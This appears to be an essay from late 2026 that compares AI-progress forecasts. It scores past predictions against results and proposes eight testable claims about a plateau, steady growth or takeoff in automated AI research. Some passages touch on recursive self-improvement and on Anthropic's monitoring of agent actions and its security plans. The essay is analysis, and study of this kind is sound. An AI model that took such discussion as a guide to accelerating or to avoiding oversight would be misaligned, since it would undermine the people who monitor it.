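| Lifland and colleagues | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 | No substantial deliberate slowdown | November 2026 |
| TheZvi | Superhuman AI Researcher | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 | No collective slowdown | November 2026 |
| Shane Legg | AGI | 65% by 2028 | None reported | November 2026 |

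### How much of the spread is real disagreement

The forecasts differ partly because they define their milestones differently. On the same Metaculus list, the date for "weakly general" AI was August 2028, four years before the date for the first general AI system. The wording of a deadline can also leave a year of uncertainty, since "by 2028" could mean before the year starts or before it ends.

Forecasts also depend on conditions. The AI Futures Project's forecast could fail if governments imposed a year's pause, even if its members had judged the technology correctly. The Forecasting Research Institute's medians assume that general AI arrives before 2100, which its median expert considers 80% likely. Allowing for the other 20%, the date by which general AI has an even chance of arriving is roughly when the conditional forecast reaches 62.5% (62.5% of 80% is 50%), some time after 2050.

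But definitions cannot explain the gap between the AI Futures Project and the institute's experts. AI that beats top experts at virtually everything is harder to build than AI that beats a 90th-percentile professional. Lifland and colleagues give the harder event a 35–65% chance before 2028, yet the experts' median for the easier one is 2050. The institute surveyed its experts in April and May, before METR's assessment of Anthropic, so they might give earlier dates now, but half a year of news is very unlikely to close a gap of more than 20 years.

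People who expect rapid progress disagree much less with each other. Their estimates for something close to full automation of AI research by the end of 2027 range from Clark's 30% to the AI Futures Project's "likely". Clark gave his estimate six months earlier, so news since then may explain some of the difference. They disagree mainly about a year or two of timing, whereas Lunt doubts that the current kind of model can reach that level of automation at all.

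### Why forecasts moved in November 2026

METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI, led several forecasters to predict earlier dates. Eli Lifland moved his median for a Superhuman AI Researcher from about 2030 to 2027. Less than three months earlier, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, had reported only slightly shorter forecasts and somewhat more confidence in them. They take METR's figures to imply that AI is making progress at least 1.7 times as fast. At the time of the update, even the most aggressive version of their model gave less than a 4% chance of this happening by November.

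They then estimated the date in several ways.

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Their existing model, keeping only runs that match METR's figures | February 2027 |
| Recent growth in AI's research judgement, continued in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Rising research uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Anthropic's automation levels | Late 2027 |
| Staff's own productivity estimates, growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |

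These methods' agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because they rely on overlapping data from one company, including staff estimates of their own productivity. If the low end of METR's range is right, AI has made Anthropic's progress only about 1.2 times as fast, and much of the reason for moving the date disappears. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and warn that their modelling may contain errors. They also have no firm explanation for why their earlier model was so far off.

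The forecasters are not independent either. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes a small community in which METR's Ajeya Cotra is married to Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member. Christiano, speaking for himself, sees a reasonable chance of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people or overthrows the government. Most of this community still expects such extreme risks in a few years, not a few months. When several members change their forecasts after reading the same heavily redacted report, their agreement adds little evidence beyond the report itself.

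TheZvi thinks many of these forecasters should have updated sooner, because OpenAI and Anthropic had already been describing the faster pace. That is a fair criticism of those who trusted the companies' accounts, but anyone who didn't had good reason to wait for an outside assessment.

### What 25 researchers expected in 2025

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) covers a wider range of views from before these changes. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 people in August and September 2025, for 40 to 60 minutes each. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two at nonprofits. The questions covered how AI would speed up AI research, whether companies would release systems that could do it, and what risks would follow.

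Seventeen of the 25 described a similar path, in which AI would first become very good at coding, then handle parts of a research project while people directed it, and finally run whole research cycles. Researchers at the leading companies mostly thought the path was clear, while academics more often saw major obstacles that would take new ideas to overcome.

Only two people clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively, but 16 interviews included technical doubts about explosive growth. Limited computing power came up in 11 interviews and limited data in five. Fifteen people distinguished having good research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected having the ideas to be harder for AI. Two of them thought the real difficulty was telling good ideas from bad ones, which AI agents did badly in the shadow evaluations of 2026.

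One company researcher made a prediction specific enough to score. The researcher assumed that METR's time horizon would double every four months and would need about five more doublings to reach 40 hours, which gives a date in spring 2027. The first model with a reported horizon of about 40 hours came out in September 2026, roughly eight months before that date.

The sample cannot show how common any of these views is. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and 25 took part. They found seven of these through publications on the subject, eight through conference workshops and ten through personal contacts and recommendations. One author grouped the themes alone, and Claude sorted the interviews into the categories used in the charts, so nobody measured how closely a second person would have agreed with either result.

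The divide between companies and universities is also hard to interpret, because both groups have reasons for their views that have little to do with the evidence. Company researchers can see unpublished progress, but people who already believe in rapid progress are more likely to join these companies, and the companies gain from making large promises to investors. Academics told the interviewers that scepticism is part of their culture and that talk of an intelligence explosion can make a colleague look like a crackpot.

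### Forecasts that were too slow

The Forecasting Research Institute's experts forecast a best score of 14% on LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a set of difficult programming problems. The actual best score was 33%.

Greenblatt made a similar mistake with time horizons. In late 2025 he extended METR's trend to the end of 2026 and got 16 hours at 50% success and three hours at 80%. Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours at 50% and about four hours at 80% in the spring, more than half a year early. Cotra guessed higher. According to Clark, she thought about 100 hours by the end of 2026 was not unreasonable. If the horizon was 40 hours in early September and doubles every 3.6 months, it will be about 85 hours at the end of December, so she may prove nearly right.

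Lunt's predictions run to the end of 2027, but one already looks doubtful. He wrote that AI would not produce important scientific breakthroughs "except by accident". On 20 November 2026, Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem from 1859, that he had developed with Claude. Inc. Russia reports that Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology finished a series of independent technical checks a week later, and that the proof passed all the main ones. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a prize for the problem, has not yet recognised it as solved. TheZvi reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic used Claude to shorten the computer-checkable proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. Alpöge's role leaves some room to dispute how much credit Claude deserves, but the result is unlikely to have been an accident.

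The proof also weakens Lunt's case for a plateau. He divides thinking into a shallow kind, which covers recall and step-by-step logic, and a deep kind, which makes new and useful connections. He thinks language models are built for the shallow kind. GPT-3 passes information through only 96 layers for each token, and a model must restart its calculation after every token with little more than the text so far. This would make it hard to explore many lines of thought and return to a promising one. If so, models should do badly at long, original proofs. Lunt could reply that mathematics needs less deep thinking than he assumed, but he would then have to explain why AI research needs more of it than mathematics does.

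His central prediction, that AI will not have fully automated AI research by the end of 2027, is still open. His prediction of agreement about a plateau is also open, though there was little sign of such agreement in November 2026. He was right that AI would stay on task for much longer without supervision.

### Forecasts that ran ahead of events

Expectations were too high in early 2025, just after the first reasoning models appeared. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, recalls reasonably compelling arguments that progress would be very fast that year, and such progress might have brought a 50% time horizon of eight hours by August. GPT-5's horizon was a little over two hours. Claude Opus 4.6 became the first model with a central estimate above eight hours in February 2026, about six months after that August date.

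The disappointment then pushed forecasts too far towards later dates. 80,000 Hours explains that, contrary to people's hopes, reasoning skills learned from mathematics and code mostly did not carry over to messier tasks, such as booking a flight. It also became clear that more than two-thirds of the improvement in reasoning models came from letting them think for longer, which gets expensive. Metaculus's date for general AI moved from July 2031 to November 2033 during 2025, then moved back by about a year by July 2026. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose steadily throughout, so the forecasts moved much more than the trend did.

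Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was too optimistic about how quickly AI would take over coding. In March 2025 he expected AI to write 90% of code within three to six months, and thought it might write essentially all of it within a year. More than a year later, AI wrote about 80% of the code at Anthropic.

*AI 2027* is harder to grade, partly because its authors did not present it as their central forecast. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* suggests reading it as an 80th-percentile fast scenario. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, had moved his median from 2027 to 2028 before publication. In the podcast interview AXRP *50* (2026), Lifland describes a trade-off between making the story likely and making it detailed enough to be useful.

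The AI 2027 team graded its own scenario and found that progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace. Second Thoughts objects that this figure mainly reflects benchmark scores and data centre construction. Uplift, which matters more for automating research, was at only 17% of the predicted level. Revenue was at 80%, and the AI 2027 team replied that it has since passed the prediction.

In the scenario, AI replaces a leading company's programmers in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, it would take about 35 months, until March 2028. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gave a similar date, moving Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028.

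By November, Lifland and colleagues thought that, if METR was right, AI was speeding up AI research about five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Naam disagrees, finding that the 80% horizon on real tasks inside OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October than the scenario implied. Both could be right, because a laboratory can get faster by using AI for many short tasks. But the scenario also depends on AI completing very long tasks alone, and Naam's data are evidence against that part.

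Lunt's more basic objection to *AI 2027* is that its calculations conceal guesses. *AI 2027* gave a 15% chance that the step from a superhuman coder to a superhuman AI researcher would take no time, and otherwise assumed that it would take two to five years of human work, which AI would shorten to months. He is right that data did not determine these numbers. But he admits that his own predictions rest on intuition, so this objection is no reason to prefer his forecast.

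### Anthropic's prediction and the checks that have come due

In March 2025, Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. By this it meant AI that surpasses Nobel laureates in most fields, works alone on tasks lasting days or weeks, and can run as millions of copies. Anthropic wrote "we expect" in one document, but in another it wrote only that such systems "could emerge" that soon. Greenblatt assumed that Anthropic meant a probability of about 50%.

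He then made the prediction testable by specifying that AI this capable should be able to do virtually all AI research, most remote scientific work in most fields, and most remote office jobs. If AI obviously can't do any of these by the start of July 2027, he counts the prediction as false. To allow earlier checks, he compressed the timeline of *AI 2027* to about 60% of its length, so that it ended in March 2027, and worked backwards from there.

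His checks cover engineering tasks inside an AI company, for a skilled engineer who has no special knowledge of the project. He suggests halving METR's 50% horizon to estimate how long such tasks can be.

| Check | Tasks AI usually completes | Speed-up of research engineers | Standing at the end of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | One day | 1.8 times | Roughly met on METR's tasks, doubtful on real work |
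| June 2026 | Two weeks | Almost 3 times | Task length missed; speed-up met only by staff estimates |
| September 2026 | Many months | About 5 times | Task length missed by a wide margin; speed-up uncertain |
| December 2026 | All research engineering | – | Not yet due, and unlikely |
| February 2027 | All AI research | – | Not yet due |

The result of the March check depends on which evidence is used. Half of Mythos Preview's 16 hours is eight hours, the working day that the fast timeline required. But OpenAI's records imply that its agents' unaided horizon on real tasks was below eight hours through July.

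The later checks are clearer. The June check, two weeks of work inside a company, would correspond to about 160 hours on METR's scale, and the September check, three months of work, to about 1,000. GPT-6 Astra reached about 40 hours in September. If that figure doubles every 3.6 months, AI would pass the June check in April 2027 and the September check in early 2028. The December check also looks out of reach, because Anthropic's staff told METR in the autumn that AI helped them mainly as an assistant.

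The speed-ups are harder to score. The productivity gains that Anthropic's staff reported would beat every check so far, but they are weak evidence.

Greenblatt expected progress three to four times slower than this timeline, so he was closer on task length. He was less accurate on the overall pace, since METR's figures imply a speedup factor of about 1.7, well above what he expected for 2026. He had also written that engineers working ten times as fast might make AI progress only about 70% faster, and he gave a 15% chance that engineers would reach that speed by the end of 2026. If METR is right, either engineers have nearly reached that speed or AI speeds up research in ways his estimate left out.

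By his own rules, he should move his forecast earlier and Anthropic should move its forecast later when progress is faster than he expected but slower than the compressed timeline. The Riemann proof does not change this, because proving unsolved theorems is only one of the abilities Amodei listed, and the prediction also covers biology, engineering and most other fields.

### What the track records say about the next step

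Sceptics have predicted test scores so poorly that another forecast of an imminent halt in benchmark progress deserves little weight. Optimists have expected AI to take over whole jobs too early, which is a good reason to add time to any forecast that infers an automated laboratory directly from a long time horizon. How much time to add is unclear, because no one has yet seen AI take over all of a leading laboratory's research.

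METR's estimate rests mainly on automatically graded tasks. It is therefore stronger evidence that forecasts of test scores were too low than that AI is close to replacing researchers, and it does not settle whether the second pattern has ended.

The revisions show how uncertain the forecasts are. A median that moves by three years in three months should have had a wide range around it, and the new median probably needs one too. Most of the recent revisions moved the date earlier, but that does not mean the next one will, because a forecaster who expected to move the date earlier again should already have done so.

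A missed date in 2027 would also be weaker evidence than an early success. Greenblatt gives "powerful AI" a 6% chance of arriving by July 2027. A miss is only 1.9 times as likely under his forecast as under a 50% forecast, while an arrival is about eight times as likely under the 50% forecast as under his. Failure by the end of 2028 would be stronger evidence for a plateau, unless a deliberate slowdown caused it. Clark has committed to treating that failure as proof of a fundamental flaw, although by his own numbers it has about a 40% chance of happening.

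## Claims that would separate the views

Much of the evidence so far fits more than one view, because people on each side can explain an unwelcome result after seeing it. A claim separates the views only if each side commits to an answer beforehand. Testing the eight claims proposed here could refute the plateau view by the end of 2028. A full test of the takeoff view will take longer, because it cannot begin until AI does a laboratory's research.

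### Why the same evidence fits both sides

Toner and colleagues doubted that data could settle the dispute in advance. If AI keeps taking over research tasks without meeting an obstacle, that could mean either that no obstacle exists or that AI hasn't reached it yet.

In *Underdetermination at the frontier*, Jang calls this a case of underdetermination, where the same evidence is compatible with rival theories. Karl Popper held that a scientific theory must make predictions that some observation could contradict. But Pierre Duhem and W. V. O. Quine argued that every prediction also relies on background assumptions, so when a prediction fails, its author can keep the theory and give up one of the assumptions.

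Jang's example is the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier. The orbit of Uranus did not match Newton's theory, so in 1846 he proposed that an unseen planet was disturbing it, and that planet turned out to be Neptune. He later used equally sound reasoning to propose that another planet, Vulcan, was disturbing Mercury's orbit, but Vulcan did not exist. The fault was in Newton's theory, and nobody could explain Mercury's orbit until Einstein published general relativity in 1915.

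Both of his explanations could at least be tested, because astronomers could look for the planet. People in the AI dispute can make their explanations testable too. Someone who blames a model's failure on the software around it can say when better software will fix the problem, and someone who thinks the automated tasks were unusually easy can name a hard one that AI will still fail in two years.

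### What one observation is worth

How far an observation should change someone's mind depends on how much more likely it is on one view than on the other:

odds afterwards = odds before × (probability if growth continues / probability if a plateau is near)

In the table, someone starts out giving each view a 50% chance. The probabilities are invented.

| Observation | Probability if growth continues | Probability if a plateau is near | Chance of continued growth afterwards |
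|---|---|---|---|
| AI takes over another routine coding task | 95% | 90% | 51% |
| Experts accept at least 7 of 30 AI papers in a shadow evaluation | 60% | 5% | 92% |
| Experts accept fewer than 7 | 40% | 95% | 30% |

The result of the coding task is almost no evidence for either view, because people on both sides expected it. Either result of the shadow evaluation would be informative, but failure would be weaker evidence than success, because even people who expect growth to continue thought failure was fairly likely.

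The calculation only works if people write down their probabilities before they see the result. Suppose AI passes the shadow evaluation, and someone who expects a plateau then decides that this had been 50% likely. With 50% in place of 5%, the same success raises the chance of continued growth to only 55%.

### What makes a claim checkable

"AI research will speed up" cannot be checked, because almost any result could count for or against it. Lunt's prediction of broad agreement about a plateau by the end of 2027 is better because it has a date, but he does not say how agreement would be measured or who would judge it.

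A checkable claim needs a measure and someone to take it, ideally with no stake in the result. Scores on the measure must still have room to rise, which excludes benchmarks that models have nearly saturated. The claim also needs a date and a threshold far enough from current values that measurement error could not determine whether the threshold appears to be met. At least two of the views must imply different results. The claim also needs a rule for when it is void, for example if the measurer withdraws the benchmark or if developers stop training.

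Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as years of progress in months or less, but they do not specify how to measure a year of progress. They admit that the term is hard to define precisely and leave the problem to future work. Anyone testing for an intelligence explosion therefore has to choose a measure, and people who dislike the result can dispute the choice.

### When developers choose to slow down

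A plateau by definition happens while developers are still trying to advance, so any test for one must distinguish disappointing results from deliberate delay. OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks in summer 2026 and later held back GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns. The Decoder reports that Anthropic wants the world to have a way to pause AI development.

A claim should be void only if developers actually train less, not if they only call for a slowdown. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up, according to ETV Bharat. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Donald Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang disagreed, The Indian Express reports. Yet in late October, by METR's estimate, Anthropic's models were still improving about twice as fast as a year earlier.

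If the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rises 14 points a year, a two-week pause would reduce the gain by about half a point, well within the error of a single score. A six-month pause would reduce it by seven points, so a year's growth would appear to have halved even if the underlying rate were steady. One workable rule is to ignore pauses totalling less than a month, extend the deadline by the length of longer ones, and void the claim if they exceed six months.

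If developers pause, extending a claim's deadline is better than voiding the claim, because pauses are probably more common when progress is fast and alarming. Suppose developers pause in 60% of cases of rapid progress and 10% of cases of a plateau, and rapid progress and a plateau are equally likely. If every pause voided the claim, 69% of the claims left to score would come from plateaus. The record would then favour the plateau view even if its supporters were no better at forecasting.

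A pause can be a reason not to count a missed threshold, but a threshold that AI passes should always count. For example, if AI passes one despite a two-month pause, the people who said it would not were wrong.

Outsiders also need to check that a pause was genuine. An auditor could confirm that the company announced the pause before it knew the results and that its training compute then fell. In a plateau, the company would keep using the compute but get little improvement. Delaying a release after training has finished should not affect a claim that counts unreleased models and dates them by the end of training.

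The tests would need a separate rule for periods when governments limit AI progress. Chan and colleagues suggest, as one option for policymakers, limiting how much capabilities may increase in a given period. Slow growth under such a limit would not show how far AI could have advanced without it.

### Eight claims for 2027 and 2028

The takeoff answers in the table assume that AI does most of a laboratory's research by the date given. Someone who expects a takeoff to start later would give the steady-growth answer until then. All the thresholds are proposals except OpenAI's target and its date.

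| Measure and date | Plateau | Steady growth | Takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's 50% time horizon at the end of 2027, on a suite with enough long tasks | Below 100 hours | 167 to 2,000 hours (a work month to a work year) | Above 2,000 hours |
| Papers that experts accept in a 30-paper shadow evaluation, by the end of 2028 | Fewer than 7 | 7 or more | At least as many as human teams with the same time and budget |
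| Length of real research tasks that AI completes half the time without help, at the end of 2028 | Below 16 hours | 40 to 167 hours | Above 167 hours |
| Share of Anthropic's research at automation level 5, in the last quarter of 2027 | None | At least 1% | At least 10% |
| ECI growth in 2027 compared with the year to October 2026, unreleased models included | Less than half | Half to double | More than double |
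| Fall during 2028 in the compute needed for a fixed score | Less than 1.7-fold | 1.7-fold to ninefold | More than ninefold |
| Research spending per additional ECI point in 2028 compared with 2026 | More than 20 times as much | One to 20 times as much | Less than in 2026 |
| OpenAI's automated AI researcher, by March 2028 | Missed | Met, or a little late | Met, and research then keeps accelerating |

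The horizon could reach the work-month threshold even if progress slowed considerably. If it was 40 hours in September 2026 and doubles every 196 days, the average since 2019, it will be about 220 hours at the end of 2027. To measure that, METR would need perhaps 20 tasks that each take a person more than 100 hours, with measured human times for at least half of them. Otherwise, someone who expects a plateau could fairly object that the result depends on guesses about task length.

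To test real research tasks, OpenAI or Anthropic could have old and new models work on the same past requests from researchers, without help. The comparison would show whether the models had improved or the researchers had just changed what they asked for. An outside auditor should choose the requests, because a company could otherwise pick those its new model handles well.

The compute thresholds are based on a recent pace of threefold yearly gains from better algorithms. Half that growth rate is a 1.7-fold yearly gain (the square root of three), and double is ninefold. In one public version of this measure, Cunningham and colleagues report that the training time needed to match GPT-2, a small model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 by 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. But a test on a model this small could miss algorithms that help only at large scale, so a laboratory would also need to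 repeat it with a large, fixed amount of compute to test the claim.

The threshold for spending starts from the cost of the largest training systems, which rose about sixfold between 2024 and 2026 while the ECI rose steadily. METR has introduced an "expenditure horizon", which measures when an AI agent becomes more expensive than a person. The Decoder points out that this measure is very informative about what AI can do alone but tells us very little about how much AI speeds up researchers. The measure would be useful alongside the spending figures, because a laboratory gains little from an automated researcher that costs more than the person it replaces.

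OpenAI's target has the clearest deadline, but whether it has been met will be the hardest to judge. Announcing the target, chief executive Sam Altman wrote, "We may totally fail at this goal" (quoted by Jang). The target's definition allows human supervision, so an announcement that OpenAI has met it should count against a plateau only if it comes with an outside report that AI chose and ran a substantial research programme for at least three months.

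The results could easily conflict. AI might pass the horizon and ECI thresholds but fail the shadow evaluation and do no work at level 5. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to find better algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful across the economy, and show that narrow capabilities could accelerate without broad ones. A similar split could appear within AI research, between tasks with a score and tasks without one. If it did, someone who expected a plateau would be wrong that growth was about to stop but right that AI could not yet replace a laboratory's researchers.

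These eight tests are also not independent. A single strong model could pass several thresholds in the same month, and five successes by one model would be much weaker evidence than one success each by five unrelated models.

### A worked claim: ECI growth in 2027

If people on all sides want to compare ECI growth in 2027 with growth in the year to October 2026, they first need to agree on which index to use, and each index should be compared only with itself. Another 29-point gain on Anthropic's index in 2027 would match the company's recent pace but would be about double the recent pace on the public index.

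| | Recent growth, points a year | Half | Double |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public ECI | 14 | 7 | 28 |
| Anthropic's index | About 29 | About 15 | About 58 |

Epoch AI's plausible range for Gemini 3 Pro extends about 3.5 points on either side of the central estimate. If two scores have independent errors of that size, the difference between them is uncertain by about five points. A measured gain of ten points could then reflect a true gain of anywhere from five to 15, which covers both a halving and no slowdown. To reduce the effect of measurement error, the claim should use a line fitted through at least four models.

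The list of models also has to be fixed in advance. TheZvi reports that published estimates of Anthropic's speed-up went from "at least" 1.5 to about 1.9 in six weeks, partly because METR added unreleased models. If people could choose the models after seeing the scores, they could move the result across a threshold.

If the public index gains 14 points in 2027, that would count against the prediction that capability growth as a whole was about to end, even though someone who expects a plateau could object that the index mostly covers tasks with checkable answers, where nobody expected progress to stop. That objection is a good reason not to infer from the gain that AI can replace researchers.

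If the index gains 30 points, someone who expects steady growth could attribute the gain to one model with unusually high training compute, as Todd did with Claude Mythos Preview. Testing that explanation would require at least three models above the old trend, and their developers would have to publish how much compute each one used. The explanation would fail if compute per model had risen no faster than before.

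If the index gains only five points, someone who expects a takeoff could object that the index misses the important gains. METR's caveats offer some support for this, including evidence that Anthropic's index has sometimes understated growth in real-world impact (reprinted in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*). But the objection would be convincing only if progress on another measure on the list, such as unaided work on real research tasks, had clearly sped up in the same year.

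Growth of five points would not prove a plateau, because the index would still be rising. Two halvings of growth in a row would be much better evidence of a ceiling than one. If growth kept halving every year from 14 points, the index would gain seven points, then 3.5, then 1.75, and fewer than 14 further points in total. Showing a takeoff would likewise take a second large increase, because a single doubling could be another step like the one that reasoning models brought in 2024.

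### A worked claim: research without people

Level 5, at which AI takes work from problem to deployment without people, is the closest published measure of research-level automation. Mint reports that Anthropic found no level 5 work in August 2026, although AI at least collaborated on more than 90% of its research. The proposed claim is that at least 1% of Anthropic's research will be at level 5 in the last quarter of 2027.

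Outsiders would have to repeat the grading, since Anthropic's own models assigned the August grades. If the true share were 1%, a random sample of 300 pieces of work would have about a 95% chance of including at least one at level 5. False positives are a bigger risk. If AI led half of the research and the grader wrongly put 2% of that work at level 5, the index would show 1% when the true share was zero. People should therefore inspect every piece that the grader puts at level 5, which would be only a few in a sample of 300.

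Someone who expects a plateau could object that the successful cases were trivial, such as an agent noticing outdated software and updating it. The claim should therefore count only work that would have taken a skilled person at least a week. It should also exclude problems an agent took from a list written by people, because choosing the problem is the part of research in dispute.

A result of zero, however, might reflect Anthropic's rules rather than the limits of its models. If Anthropic required a person to approve every change to an important system, level 5 work could stay at zero even if AI were able to deploy those changes safely alone. Cunningham and colleagues make a similar distinction between research that AI could do and research that a company lets it do. Anthropic already passes every agent action through an automatic monitor and sends about 50 of the most serious cases a week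 to people.

Auditors could avoid this problem by also counting work in which a person approved the AI's result without changing it. Approval would be only a safety rule if reviewers accepted nearly everything unchanged, but AI would still need their judgement if they often rejected or redirected its work.

To see how much the result should matter, suppose someone gives each of the three views a one-third chance. They think level 5 work has a 10% chance of reaching 1% by the date if the plateau view is right, 60% if steady growth is right, and 90% if takeoff is right.

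| Result | Plateau | Steady growth | Takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1% at level 5 | 6% | 38% | 56% |
| Less than 1% | 64% | 29% | 7% |

With these invented numbers, success would nearly rule out a plateau but only slightly favour takeoff over steady growth. To distinguish those two, Anthropic would have to measure the pace of its progress again after the share had grown. The wait might be short, given how quickly level 4 work grew during 2026.

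### Anthropic's threshold for acceleration

Anthropic has set a threshold that could also serve as a test. According to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the company will reach it when its AI speeds up research enough to make two years of progress in one. By then, Anthropic plans to have made its AI harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its own AI development.

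METR estimates that Anthropic's pace has doubled, but it attributes only about 80% of the increase to AI, so AI's contribution alone falls short of a doubling. If that share stayed the same, Anthropic's overall pace would have to reach 2.25 times the old rate for AI alone to account for a doubling (80% of 1.25 is 1). METR would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3, a range that includes this threshold. Anthropic's promised analysis should therefore specify whether it counts the whole acceleration or only the part due to AI.

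The company also has a reason to estimate low, because crossing the threshold means that its security measures should be ready. Some investors, though, might welcome a high figure. So an outside estimate is more valuable here than for most of the other claims.

Crossing the threshold would be good evidence that AI matters a lot to AI research, but it would not separate the three views. A doubled pace could be followed by a plateau, steady growth at the new rate or further acceleration. A second doubling would separate the views much better. On Anthropic's index, that would be roughly 60 points a year, about four times the rate before October 2025. If that happened by the end of 2028 without a matching increase in training compute, the steady-growth view would be hard to defend.

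### When each view should give way

Someone who believes AI progress will plateau must concede if outside observers confirm that AI has run a leading laboratory's research for three months without human direction. Conceding sooner would be reasonable if, by the end of 2028, METR's time horizon has passed one work month, experts have accepted 12 of 30 papers in a shadow evaluation, and one laboratory has done 10% of its research at level 5 for two consecutive quarters. The believer could then still argue that some tasks will always need people, but that would be a version of the steady-growth view, since capability would have kept rising.

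The plateau view also needs a deadline, or its supporters could postpone the plateau forever. Its strongest arguments are that compute will grow more slowly and human text will run short, and both constraints should take effect around 2029. If the ECI, counting unreleased models, is still rising at at least half its recent rate at the end of 2030, those arguments will have failed.

Someone who expects steady growth should accept that a plateau has arrived if the ECI grows at less than a quarter of its recent rate for two years in a row while developers keep increasing their training compute. They should accept that a takeoff is under way if the pace doubles twice within three years and outside reviewers attribute most of the change to AI.

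Takeoff is a prediction about what happens after automation, so its main deadline should run from then. With Chan and colleagues' starting pace and their average value for the returns to research effort, the pace of progress would roughly double within two years of full automation, even if doubling the number of AI researchers made progress only 1.4 times as fast. If the pace has not doubled by then, people who expect a takeoff should concede that experiments, training runs or diminishing returns are holding progress back, as the sceptics predicted.

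Forecasts of an early takeoff also need a date for testing them. The first could be mid-2028, because some tentative extrapolations cited by Chan and colleagues suggest that AI will by then complete research projects that last months. Even if AI's time horizon on METR's tasks doubled only every 196 days, its average since 2019, it would grow from 40 hours in September 2026 to about 400 hours by mid-2028, more than two work months. A much shorter horizon would mean that growth had fallen below that average.

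If no takeoff has begun by the end of 2028, the date Clark chose, that should start to count against an early takeoff. Someone evenly divided between his forecast of 60% and a sceptic's 10% would then lower the chance they give Clark's view from 50% to 31%. That drop would be substantial but would not refute his view, and a takeoff could still begin later.

Naam, who doubts that a takeoff is near, says he will recalibrate as new evidence comes in and that there are things everyone should track. His argument relies on several measurements, and the right-hand column lists proposed thresholds for results that would weaken it. Naam did not set these thresholds.

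| Measurement | Naam's current reading | Result that would weaken his case |
|---|---|---|
| Real research tasks that AI completes 80% of the time | Minutes long | A working day or longer by the end of 2027 |
| Experiments per researcher as token use grows | 1.6 times as many for 124 times the tokens | Twice as many for four times the tokens |
| Progress on hard problems from adding agents | Each tenfold increase adds the same or less | Each tenfold increase adds more than the last |
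| Strength of the feedback loop | A fifth to a tenth of what a self-sustaining loop needs | More than half of what it needs |

Naam also expects self-improvement to need conceptual breakthroughs, and he doubts that large numbers of today's agents can make them. An AI system would provide strong evidence against him if it came up with an idea that changed how laboratories train their models, as the transformer did, but not if it only made an existing method faster.

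### What laboratories would have to publish

Most of these claims depend on data that only the laboratories have.

| Data | What it would help to test |
|---|---|
| Scores and end-of-training dates for unreleased models | ECI growth |
| Compute used to train each model since 2024 | Progress at fixed compute |
| Research spending, split between staff, experiments and AI agents | The cost of each capability gain |
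| How often people step in, by length of task | Unaided work on real research tasks |
| Share of research at each automation level | Level 5 work |
| Share of important improvements that came from AI | Anthropic's acceleration threshold |

Cunningham and colleagues ask for the compute and spending figures, and for the number of researchers and engineers at each seniority level. Toner and colleagues suggest tracking the gap between internal and public models, and the share of experimental compute used for experiments that AI designed. They also suggest counting the improvements for which an AI system would deserve first authorship, which is easier to judge than the share of a whole project that was automated.

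Some of this could start soon. Anthropic plans to publish its measurements regularly and says other laboratories could release comparable ones, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no standard method and that using AI to grade AI's work is risky. If two laboratories graded a sample of each other's work, with secret details removed, they could at least find out whether they mean the same thing by level 4.

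Voluntary reports may not be enough. Chan and colleagues find that current reporting rules either do not properly cover companies' use of AI in their own research or do not specify which indicators to report. They propose standard reports to governments and outside auditors, with stronger requirements for the companies whose models are best at AI research. TheZvi supports having the US Congress subpoena Anthropic for METR's full report.

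Compulsory reporting also has drawbacks. Some CSET workshop participants with government experience said that AI companies already share useful information informally, and Toner and colleagues warn that strict rules could give company lawyers more control over that information. They suggest that governments could receive the detailed data while the public gets a more general account.

Several of the claims can be tested without disclosing much that a competitor could use. The date training ended, a single ECI score and the share of tasks that needed human help do not reveal how a laboratory improved its model. Compute and spending figures are more sensitive, but an auditor could confirm that a threshold had been passed without publishing them. A laboratory could also publish the figures after a year, still in time to score claims about 2027 and 2028 before the end of the decade.

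Even full records cannot show what researchers would have achieved without AI. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a controlled experiment with the same researchers working with and without AI would be hard to organise but extremely informative. A laboratory could make the experiment more practical by restricting some teams to last year's model for a few weeks, though those teams would work more slowly.
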